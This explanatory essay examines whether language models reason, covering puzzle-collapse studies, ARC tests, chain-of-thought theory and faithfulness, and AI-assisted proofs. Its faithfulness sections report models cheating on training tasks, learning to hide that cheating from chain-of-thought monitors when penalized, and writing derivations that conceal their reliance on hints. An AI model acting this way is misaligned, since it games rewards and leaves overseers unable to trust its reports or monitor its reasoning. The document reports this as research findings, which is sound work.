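The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. A program checked every move. On small puzzles, ordinary language models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight discs. Near that point they also wrote shorter chains of thought, though they were well under the length limit.

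Giving the models a procedure for solving the puzzle did not help. This surprised the researchers, because following a procedure should be easier than finding one. They concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize to larger puzzles.

The Tower of Hanoi has a simple solution. To move ten discs, move the top nine to the spare peg, move the largest disc to its destination, and then move the nine on top of it. Moving nine discs works the same way, and so on down to one. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs need

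2ⁿ − 1

moves. Ten discs need 1,023. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes the whole list without an error with probability

0.999^1,023 ≈ 0.36

This table gives the chance of a flawless solution for several sizes and levels of accuracy:

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
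| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

A model can therefore score near zero on a large puzzle and still be highly accurate on single moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved the puzzle with eight discs in 18.2% of attempts, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate, it would solve seven discs 43% of the time and ten discs only about once in a thousand attempts. Such a drop need not mean that the model lost an ability as the puzzle grew.

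Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy per move, however, seems to have fallen as the puzzle grew. It sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. If errors were independent and equally likely at every move, the first one would come about equally early whatever the number of discs.

### Four objections to the Apple study

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, argues that the collapse came from the design of the tests. One objection is that long answers exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 discs takes about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 discs takes about 82,000. But a list for eight discs takes only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit cannot explain a collapse at that size.

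Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long. In one rerun, a model wrote that it would stop for that reason. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that the first wrong move with eight discs typically came around move 40 of 255. Stopping early would leave an incomplete list with no wrong moves, so it does not explain those failures.

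The objection to River Crossing was right. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues originally counted every failure to solve it against the models. They later restricted the test to fewer than six pairs but kept their conclusion, because most of the models had already failed the three-pair version, which takes only 11 moves.

Other critics blamed the random picking of tokens, so Shojaee and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 always take the most probable token. The model then failed completely at eight discs, whereas with random picking it had solved some eight-disc puzzles and failed completely only at nine. Random picking therefore did not cause the collapse, but accumulated errors still could have, since the most probable token can also be wrong.

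Lawsen's most interesting objection was that models could solve a much larger puzzle if they were asked for a program that prints the solution. He tried this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 on a puzzle with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The program can be short because it only has to state how to extend the solution for any number of discs to one more.

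Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't show that a model understands the puzzle. They compare Lawsen's test to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. They are right that a model could reproduce this program from memory, but an error in a list of 1,023 moves doesn't show that the model lacks the method, just as a mistake in a long multiplication doesn't show that a person can't multiply.

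The finding that a supplied procedure did not help is also weaker evidence than it seems. A model that can already write the program for the Tower of Hanoi gains little from being shown it. To meet this criticism, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. But the procedure they supplied for it was to try possible moves and go back after a dead end. The model still had to search for the solution, and that search can take far more steps than the solution itself.

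### What later reruns found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. The model still failed consistently at about eight discs. When two copies of it took turns, they began to struggle at four discs, often making legal moves back and forth without progress. Answer length therefore does not fully explain the failures, at least for that model.

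The results for River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat that holds three.

The number of people is a poor measure of this puzzle's difficulty. With a boat that holds four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. Each actor always stays with their own agent, so the rule about other people's agents is never broken. One hundred pairs need 197 crossings, all following the same pattern. With five pairs and a boat that holds three, there is no such simple pattern, and few sequences of crossings work. It is therefore risky to infer a limit on reasoning from the size at which a model fails, because a long solution can be easier to find than a short one.

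In *BeyondBench* (2025), Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues generated fresh problems for 101 models and excluded any whose solution would exceed a model's output limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 56% of the hardest set, which includes the Tower of Hanoi, sudoku and logic grids. Accuracy generally fell sharply as problems became more complex. GPT-5's overall accuracy dropped by about 17% when it could not run programs or use other tools. So Apple's broader finding, that the reasoning models of 2025 became unreliable as problems grew, did not depend on its faulty River Crossing items.

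Newer models are better at this. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says Apple's results came from a quirk in how now-obsolete models were trained, and that models from GPT-5.5 on do not have the problem. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks newer models have mostly raised the limit rather than removed it, because he believes they rely on "approximate retrieval" from their training data. Tal Linzen of New York University, whose lab had got results similar to Apple's, says people want a system that applies a procedure reliably, whether or not they call that reasoning.

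### Right answers from unintended rules

Lists of moves show whether a model carried out a method correctly, while other tests check whether it found the intended method. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles with grids of colored cells. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a set of simpler puzzles of this kind, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

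Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute gave 480 ConceptARC tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The text version used the digits 0 to 9 for the colors. The models had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words. The group judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

One task requires removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit for their color, and remove the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong grid in the test. Another task requires picking the color in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the rarest digits and take the second smallest, or the only one if there was no second, and this happened to give the right answer.

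Such rules would fail the simplest test described so far. The digits are arbitrary names for colors, so swapping the digits that stand for red and blue doesn't change the puzzle, but it can change the result of a rule that sorts by digit.

These are the results when the models had a moderate budget for reasoning and could run programs:

| Model | Right grids, text | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Right grids, images | Intended rule stated, images |
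|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who worked from images, got 73% of the grids right, and about 7% of their right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. With text input, o3 matched people's score, but its rules showed that it found the intended idea less often than that score suggested.

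But with images, the scores, including Gemini's 5.8%, understated how often the models understood the task. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. For example, they often misjudged the size of the grid in the picture, an error unrelated to understanding the rule.

The comparison with people is incomplete. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave with right answers, and had no rules for people's wrong answers. People also never worked with digits, which make rules about numbers more likely. The researchers acknowledge that people might use similar shortcuts with digits. A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, but in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the model's grid matched its stated rule, whether the grid was right or wrong.

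### Five uses of one rule

By 2026 the best models solved most of the original ARC puzzles. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, asked whether a model that can apply a rule can also use it in other ways. For each puzzle, the model had to:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- decide which of five before-and-after pairs follow it;
- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
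- work backward from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid.

Five models attempted 400 public puzzles: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. In the ordinary test, the models got 63% to 89% of the grids right. They passed all five new tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points. Kimi had the lowest score in the ordinary test but passed all five new tests almost twice as often as MiniMax, so the ordinary score was a poor guide to flexible use.

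Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. To separate this effect from a real difficulty with new uses, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2% of trials with one test repeated five times. Much of the apparent inability to transfer a rule is therefore unreliability that also appears when the same test is repeated.

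The models also contradicted themselves. The researchers looked at cases where a model had written a correct program for a rule but then made a mistake in another test. Only 21% of those mistakes agreed with the model's own program, which would have rejected the other answers. But the model answered each question in a separate conversation, so it could not look back at its program as a person who had just written down a rule could.

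The researchers then made 50 new puzzles, to exclude any that might be in the training data. The models passed all five tests on these puzzles only 1% to 8% of the time. Writing a program was the hardest test, with success rates of 6% to 25%, and working backward was the easiest, at 29% to 71%. Most of the models ran with low reasoning effort, so the figures probably understate what they can do. There is no human score for comparison because no group of people took the five tests, though at least one team member other than the puzzle's author had found the right grid for each puzzle.

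### Ten grids for each rule

An ordinary ARC puzzle has only a few test grids, so a model can pass with a rule that works most of the time. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and tested only models with public parameters. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

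For some puzzles, the model had a rule that worked every time. For many others, it had part of the rule, or had the whole rule but applied it unreliably. If it always had either the right rule or nothing, it would solve all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles and none in the others. If it had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). The actual share was between these two figures.

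Accuracy also depended on the kind of rule. Qwen3.5-27B got 83% of the grids right when the rule depended on the center of something, but only 36% when it had to judge whether objects were the same or different, and 33% when it had to count. The researchers had checked by hand that the examples determined each rule. In 69% of the puzzles, every grid was solved by at least one model, so faulty puzzles cannot explain most of the failures.

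A small network trained only on these puzzles solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles when it had three examples of each rule, and in 58% when it had 24. Three examples may have left the network with too many rules that fitted them, as the tank pictures did in Dreyfus's legend.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity after it processed the examples. Suppose a puzzle that moves an object is compared with two randomly chosen puzzles, one that also moves an object and one that does something else. In the layer where the pattern was clearest, the activity was more similar for the two puzzles with the same operation about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This fell only to about 72% for puzzles whose grids looked alike. The model therefore represents something about what a rule does as well as what the grids look like. Mondorf and colleagues did not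 test whether changing this activity changed the answers, so the model may not use it to solve the puzzles.

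## Does the written chain of thought do the reasoning?

Most of the strongest models write a long text before they answer, sometimes many pages, with remarks such as "wait" or "aha". Developers call this text a chain of thought, which suggests that the reasoning happens in the text. Arguments about whether it does often mix three questions: whether writing the text improves the answers, whether the text describes how the model reached them, and whether the process should be called "reasoning".

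### From prompts to rewards

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Gur-Ari and colleagues, 2021) found that language models that wrote realistic text still struggled with tasks that take many steps, such as adding integers or running a program. The same models did much better when they wrote down the intermediate results. In 2022 researchers got similar improvements by showing a model a few worked solutions, or just by adding "think step by step" to the question. OpenAI's o1 (2024), the first of the reasoning models, writes out intermediate steps without a special prompt.

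DeepSeek trained R1 by rewarding only right final answers, so an attempt that reaches the right answer through a wrong step gets the same reward as a flawless one. The reward makes everything in a successful attempt more probable, including the text before the answer.

This method favors whatever text leads to right answers, whether or not a reader can follow it. An early version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek then trained the model on readable English examples, which made its answers less accurate.

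### What a single pass cannot do

A transformer calculates each token with a fixed number of layers, however hard the problem is. Suppose five cups stand in the order A B C D E. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2 gives B A C D E, then swapping those in positions 2 and 3 gives B C A D E, and then swapping those in positions 1 and 4 gives D C A B E. A model that writes down each new order only has to apply one swap to the last order it wrote, but one that must give the final order at once has to work through all the swaps within its layers.

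The model could use fewer layers by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds, and about 1,000 take ten. But longer lists need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed, so this method also fails when the list is long enough.

Complexity theorists have a more general result. As *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains, nearly all known results place what a transformer can do in one pass inside a class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems even if each gate only checks whether enough of its inputs are on, and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that tracking five objects through a list of rearrangements of any length is impossible without written steps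 and possible with them. The result depends on these assumptions:

- TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems for circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. This is a standard assumption in the field.
- The model stores its internal numbers with limited precision.
- The number of layers stays the same as the list gets longer.

The amount of text matters as well. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a transformer gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number of steps grows in proportion to that length, a transformer can solve any problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading of the input. Tracking the cups is such a problem, because the machine only has to remember which of 120 possible orders is current. With still more steps and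 an idealized form of attention, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

These theorems describe what a transformer could do with the right parameters, not what it will learn in training. They also have little bearing on lists of a particular length. If each of 60 layers could do one round of pairing, a model could handle 2⁶⁰ swaps, far more than any text contains. So the theorems explain why written steps can help, but not why a given model fails at, say, 30 swaps.

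### Dots in place of steps

A longer text also gives a model more positions at which to calculate, even if the text is meaningless. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested whether the extra positions alone can help. Its main task was to decide whether a list contains three items whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in each position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items do, because their first digits add up to 10 (1 + 7 + 2) and so do their second digits (0 + 3 + 7).

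Researchers trained a small transformer with 34 million parameters and four layers. On lists of 12 items, it was right 100% of the time when a row of dots separated the question from the answer. Without the dots it was right 66% of the time, close to chance.

The dots help here because the model can add a different pair of items at each dot, without needing the result from any other pair, and then look for a third item that completes the sum. With the cups, however, each order depends on the one before. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with added dots is still limited to TC⁰, so dots cannot replace written steps for long lists of swaps.

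The small model was also hard to train. It learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples had the sums of the pairs written out. Training on dots alone didn't work, and training on worked solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones failed in nearly all runs.

Commercial models of 2023 gained nothing from dots, but some newer ones do without any special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, which has a trillion. They added dots, or a count such as "1 2 3 4 5", between the question and the answer. These are DeepSeek V3's results:

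| Task | Example | Right without filler | Right with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a fact | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% | 72% |
| Add two facts | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% | 24% |
| Find a letter in a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% | 70% |
| Solve linked equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? | 31% | 61% |

Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate values, such as Mozart's age of 35, from the model's activity at the dots. When they replaced this activity with activity from a run with a different fact, the model gave the answer that fitted the other fact 13% of the time, so in those cases it was using what it had calculated at the dots.

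With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This fits the theory that dots give the model more room to compute within one pass, while written steps let it start the next pass from an earlier result.

### Traces from the wrong maze

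*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, tested whether the written steps have to be about the right problem. The group trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A standard search program called A* solved 500,000 mazes and recorded each cell it considered. One transformer learned to write this record, or trace, before the path. A second learned from the same mazes and paths, but with each trace taken from a different maze. A third learned without traces.

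On new mazes of the same type, the model without traces found a correct path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the model with correct traces and 83.3% for the model with swapped traces. On a more open type of maze, the model with swapped traces did much better than the model with correct traces (89.1% against 56.2%).

A trace from the wrong maze does not show where the walls are in the maze the model is solving, but it still has a regular format and includes general information, such as which cells are neighbors. Consistency seems to matter, because accuracy fell when only some of the traces were swapped, but recovered when nearly all were.

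Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with rewards for correct paths. The first swapped model rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, although its traces remained irrelevant. On the open mazes, the model with correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. So rewarding correct answers can improve a model's accuracy even as the steps it writes become less reliable.

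These models were small and had a single task. An existing model with 8 billion parameters gave broadly similar results after further training. But in both cases the models learned to imitate traces that the researchers supplied, whereas a large reasoning model develops much of its text through rewards. The answer in this task is also a list of moves, so a model can work out the path one move at a time while writing the answer, even if the trace is useless. It could not do this if the answer were a single number.

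The traces were sometimes related to success. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of the correct paths from the model trained on correct traces came with a fully valid trace. In a separate test with harder mazes, this share fell to about 52%.

### How many steps affect the answer?

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, studied the text that existing reasoning models write. They slightly changed the numbers in one step and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

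score = (effect with earlier steps intact + effect with earlier steps changed) / 2

Suppose changing a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they are not. The step's score is (0.02 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.16. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less.

The researchers tested eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead.

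So a large part of the text was unnecessary, but the rest was needed. A low score doesn't prove that a step served no purpose. Checking a correct result leaves the answer unchanged, but the check would have been useful if the result had been wrong. But Zhao and colleagues found cases where a model wrote a correct check after an altered step and then ignored it. Their method covers mainly mathematics, and they describe it as approximate.

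*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from the written steps had little effect on performance, and concludes that the text mainly stores intermediate results. *State over Tokens* (2025) also distinguishes between the state of a calculation, which tokens carry from one pass to the next, and the English text that a reader sees in them. A token can carry that state without meaning to the model what it means to the reader.

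### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati's hypothesis that models rely on "approximate retrieval" would explain why the words in a chain of thought seem to matter so little. He told Quanta Magazine that this retrieval is between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares the chain of thought to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. Related words may help, but the exact words hardly matter if they bring up something useful.

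Kambhampati and colleagues express part of this idea as an inequality. If T is a task and A is the added text, then

P(the model solves T when given T and A) > P(the model solves T when given T alone)

On this view, reward training teaches the model to write an A that makes success more likely, whether or not A makes sense to anyone. The hypothesis would also explain why reasoning models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and so provide plenty of rewards. But the inequality doesn't distinguish retrieval from reasoning, since a correct derivation also makes success more likely.

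Kambhampati and colleagues want people to stop calling this text "thoughts", which they consider a case of the wishful naming that McDermott criticized. Their best argument comes from an experiment by their group, in which people who could not check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they also saw the chain of thought or a summary of it. The length of the text is also a misleading sign of a problem's difficulty. A transformer trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long traces for a grid with no walls between the start and the goal.

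They also argue that "aha" cannot mark a sudden insight, because the model's next pass differs from the previous one only by that token. This argument is less convincing, because one token can change a calculation a great deal, as "feared" and "advocated" did in the sentences about the police and the protesters.

### When the content is necessary

The cup example is a problem for the view that the text only helps the model recall what it has stored. A long list of random swaps is almost certainly new to the model, so there is no stored result to recall. If the complexity assumptions hold, a transformer cannot solve such lists at every length unless its text carries information about the intermediate orders of the cups, though this information could be in a code that no reader understands.

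In the small models that Aswal and colleagues trained from GPT-2, whether the intermediate steps needed content depended on the task. On grade-school arithmetic, a model that wrote its steps in words got 41.9% right, while a control model with fixed tokens, which carry no results forward, got 26.4%. But on questions about a network of facts, the control model got 95.4% right and the model that wrote its steps got 79.0%.

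Scott Emmons and others, cited by Brauer and colleagues, also argue that when a task is hard enough that a model needs its chain of thought to do it, the model struggles to hide its plans from a monitor that reads the text. Bowen Baker and others found that during training at OpenAI, a model's chain of thought often revealed when it was cheating on its task. These are reasons to think that the text is sometimes part of the calculation.

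Developers tend to make stronger claims about the chain of thought. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the company's model reasons as a human would, and that anyone can look at the chain of thought behind a proof it found in 2026. But OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the original text private, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests by Zhao and colleagues on their strongest models. Bubeck is right that results from small or older models may not apply to the newest ones, and the other researchers in the article agree. But a model's good answers alone do not show that its chain of thought works as he describes.

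### Does the text report what happened inside?

An explanation is faithful if it identifies the causes that mattered and correctly describes how they led to the answer. A chain of thought can improve an answer without being faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks.

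In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C". If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned such hints about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Researchers also gave a Claude model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backward from the hint to an intermediate value of 0.8.

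Models can also correct errors without acknowledging them. For example, a model may write that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value, 13, when adding. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 was a similar failure, though the model gave that account after its answer.

Training affects what a model writes in its chain of thought. In a different test with hints, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3, which had no comparable reasoning training. But when Baker and others penalized a model for text that revealed cheating, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

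Tests with hints may overstate the problem, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. They mostly use questions that a model can answer without much written work, so they are weaker evidence about problems where the model needs the written steps. A chain of thought that leaves out some causes of an answer can still help a person find an error. But relying on it alone is risky, and many researchers do. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers, and estimated that 217 of them depended on the chain of thought being a faithful account. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

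### Does the process deserve the name?

Whether the process is reasoning depends partly on the definition. Millière and Buckner describe a demanding definition from the philosopher Paul Boghossian, who holds that a person draws an inference only if they take the premises to justify the conclusion. This seems to require beliefs. If language models have none, they do not reason by this definition, even if they give good answers and their text accurately describes how they produced them.

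The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers a distinction that is easier to test. Some calculations depend on particular contents, as when a model completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". Others work the same way whatever the contents are. Anyone can infer Q from "if P, then Q" and "P", whether P is about cats or interest rates.

Transformers can learn the second kind of calculation. Millière and Buckner describe one that learned to follow chains of variables in short programs. Given a = b, b = c and c = 7, it could work out that a is 7. Interventions on its activity confirmed that its method did not depend on the particular letters or numbers. Large language models can also have a general mechanism for logical arguments, but their knowledge of the world may override it when a valid conclusion is false.

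By this looser standard, a model that correctly updates the order of the cups after each swap is reasoning, and the text is part of the process because the next step depends on it. A model that recites a memorized solution isn't reasoning, even if every line is valid. The standard also doesn't require readable text. DeepSeek V3 correctly solved linked equations 61% of the time after a row of dots that was the same for every problem, even though the right answer changed with the numbers.

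## What do proofs of open problems and results in paid work show about reasoning?

When a model solves a textbook problem, it may have memorized the solution. Open problems have no known solution to memorize, and language models solved many of them in 2026.

One was the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have at most five such pairs, when they form two equilateral triangles with a shared side. The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that for large n, this maximum grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI system found a counterexample, according to Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*. Quanta Magazine reports that the system was a general-purpose reasoning model and solved the problem in one attempt.

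On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 of roughly 4,000 problems, about 9%. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of computing at the level of the ChatGPT Pro service. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error.

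### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many there are below any given number. For one million, the estimate is about 78,627, which is 129 more than the true count of 78,498, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*.

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 is about where a related function, the zeta function, equals zero. It is equivalent to a limit on the error in Gauss's estimate. For every x from 2,657 upward,

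error < √x × ln x / (8π)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For one million, the limit is about 550. Computers can confirm this for one value of x after another, but only a proof covers them all.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The proof also covers a generalized hypothesis about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) dates the work from October 6 to November 16.

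Alpöge chose the approach. In his letter, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, he says that two quite different ideas had worked together in a simplified version of the problem, and that he guided the work toward a similar situation in the real one. The argument derives from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 work, which settled a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting.

To prove an upper limit on the number of solutions of an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has every solution as a repeated root. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, there can be at most ten solutions. Derivatives show whether a root is repeated, but nobody knows how to differentiate whole numbers in the same way.

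The new proof replaces this step with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested how long the chain should be. A sum over the primes up to X needs about √X links, so a sum over the primes up to a million needs about 1,000. Alpöge says Claude made tens of contributions like this and "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

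### What a proof checker establishes

Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, instead of an ordinary paper. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps and a few axioms. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that mathematicians can write "sorry" in place of a step they have not yet proved and carry on. The Riemann hypothesis used to be stated in Lean with "sorry" in place of a proof.

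Lean's kernel cannot check whether a theorem states what its author meant to prove. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes but types "odd numbers" instead of "primes". Lean will accept a trivial proof, since any even number n is the sum of the odd numbers 1 and n − 1.

This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had already written a formal statement of it for Lean's library, in a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. Alpöge proved exactly that statement. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

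The kernel can also have bugs, so people ran the proof through several separately written checkers. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof.

A paper can be described as "checked in Lean" even when its main result was not checked. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (xenaproject, 2026) reports that around 45% of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with Lean code. According to a passage from the same post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only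 a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* makes a stronger complaint about a later OpenAI proof in mathematical physics. It argues that the company presented the theorem as part of a famous prize problem, although the problem's official description excludes that kind of proof.

Lean also doesn't show how a proof was found. It would accept the same file from a mathematician, a language model or a program that typed at random.

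### Copying, recombining and searching

Claude cannot have copied a finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its training data, because there was none. Understanding AI reports that the known rival, an unfinished 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, became public only hours after Alpöge's proof. This rules out both literal repetition and the idea that the model simply produced the most common continuation in its training data.

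Claude may still have combined known methods, as mathematicians usually do. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that the problem would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unlinked areas. Such a connection would still combine known ideas, and finding it can be the whole difficulty. Approximate retrieval might explain how a model finds the parts, but it's less clear how it could supply the right length for a chain that nobody had built.

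Another possibility is that the model guessed and the checker rejected the wrong guesses. Hindustan Times points out that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, and a mathematician can still trust the one that passes the check.

A checker makes long proofs far more reliable. A later version of Alpöge's proof is 76,000 lines long. Without a checker, a model that gets each line right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would write a flawless proof of that length about once in 10³³ attempts. If a checker tests every line, even a model that is right only half the time has a 99.9% chance of getting a given line right within ten tries. So the kind of error that ruins a long list of moves in the Tower of Hanoi need not ruin a long proof.

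But a checker can only reject wrong attempts, and random guessing would practically never produce even a short proof of a difficult theorem, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. The number theorist Frank Calegari borrows the image of a library that holds every possible book, in which Alpöge found the right one. Finding it is most of the difficulty. The model had to propose useful steps often enough for the checking to help, in an argument that nobody had made before.

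To do that, it had to respond to the relevant features of the argument. This is context-sensitive reasoning in the modest sense defined at the start, at least within mathematics. The unit distance result also supports this, because Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed the suggestion that the model had needed Lean to find it.

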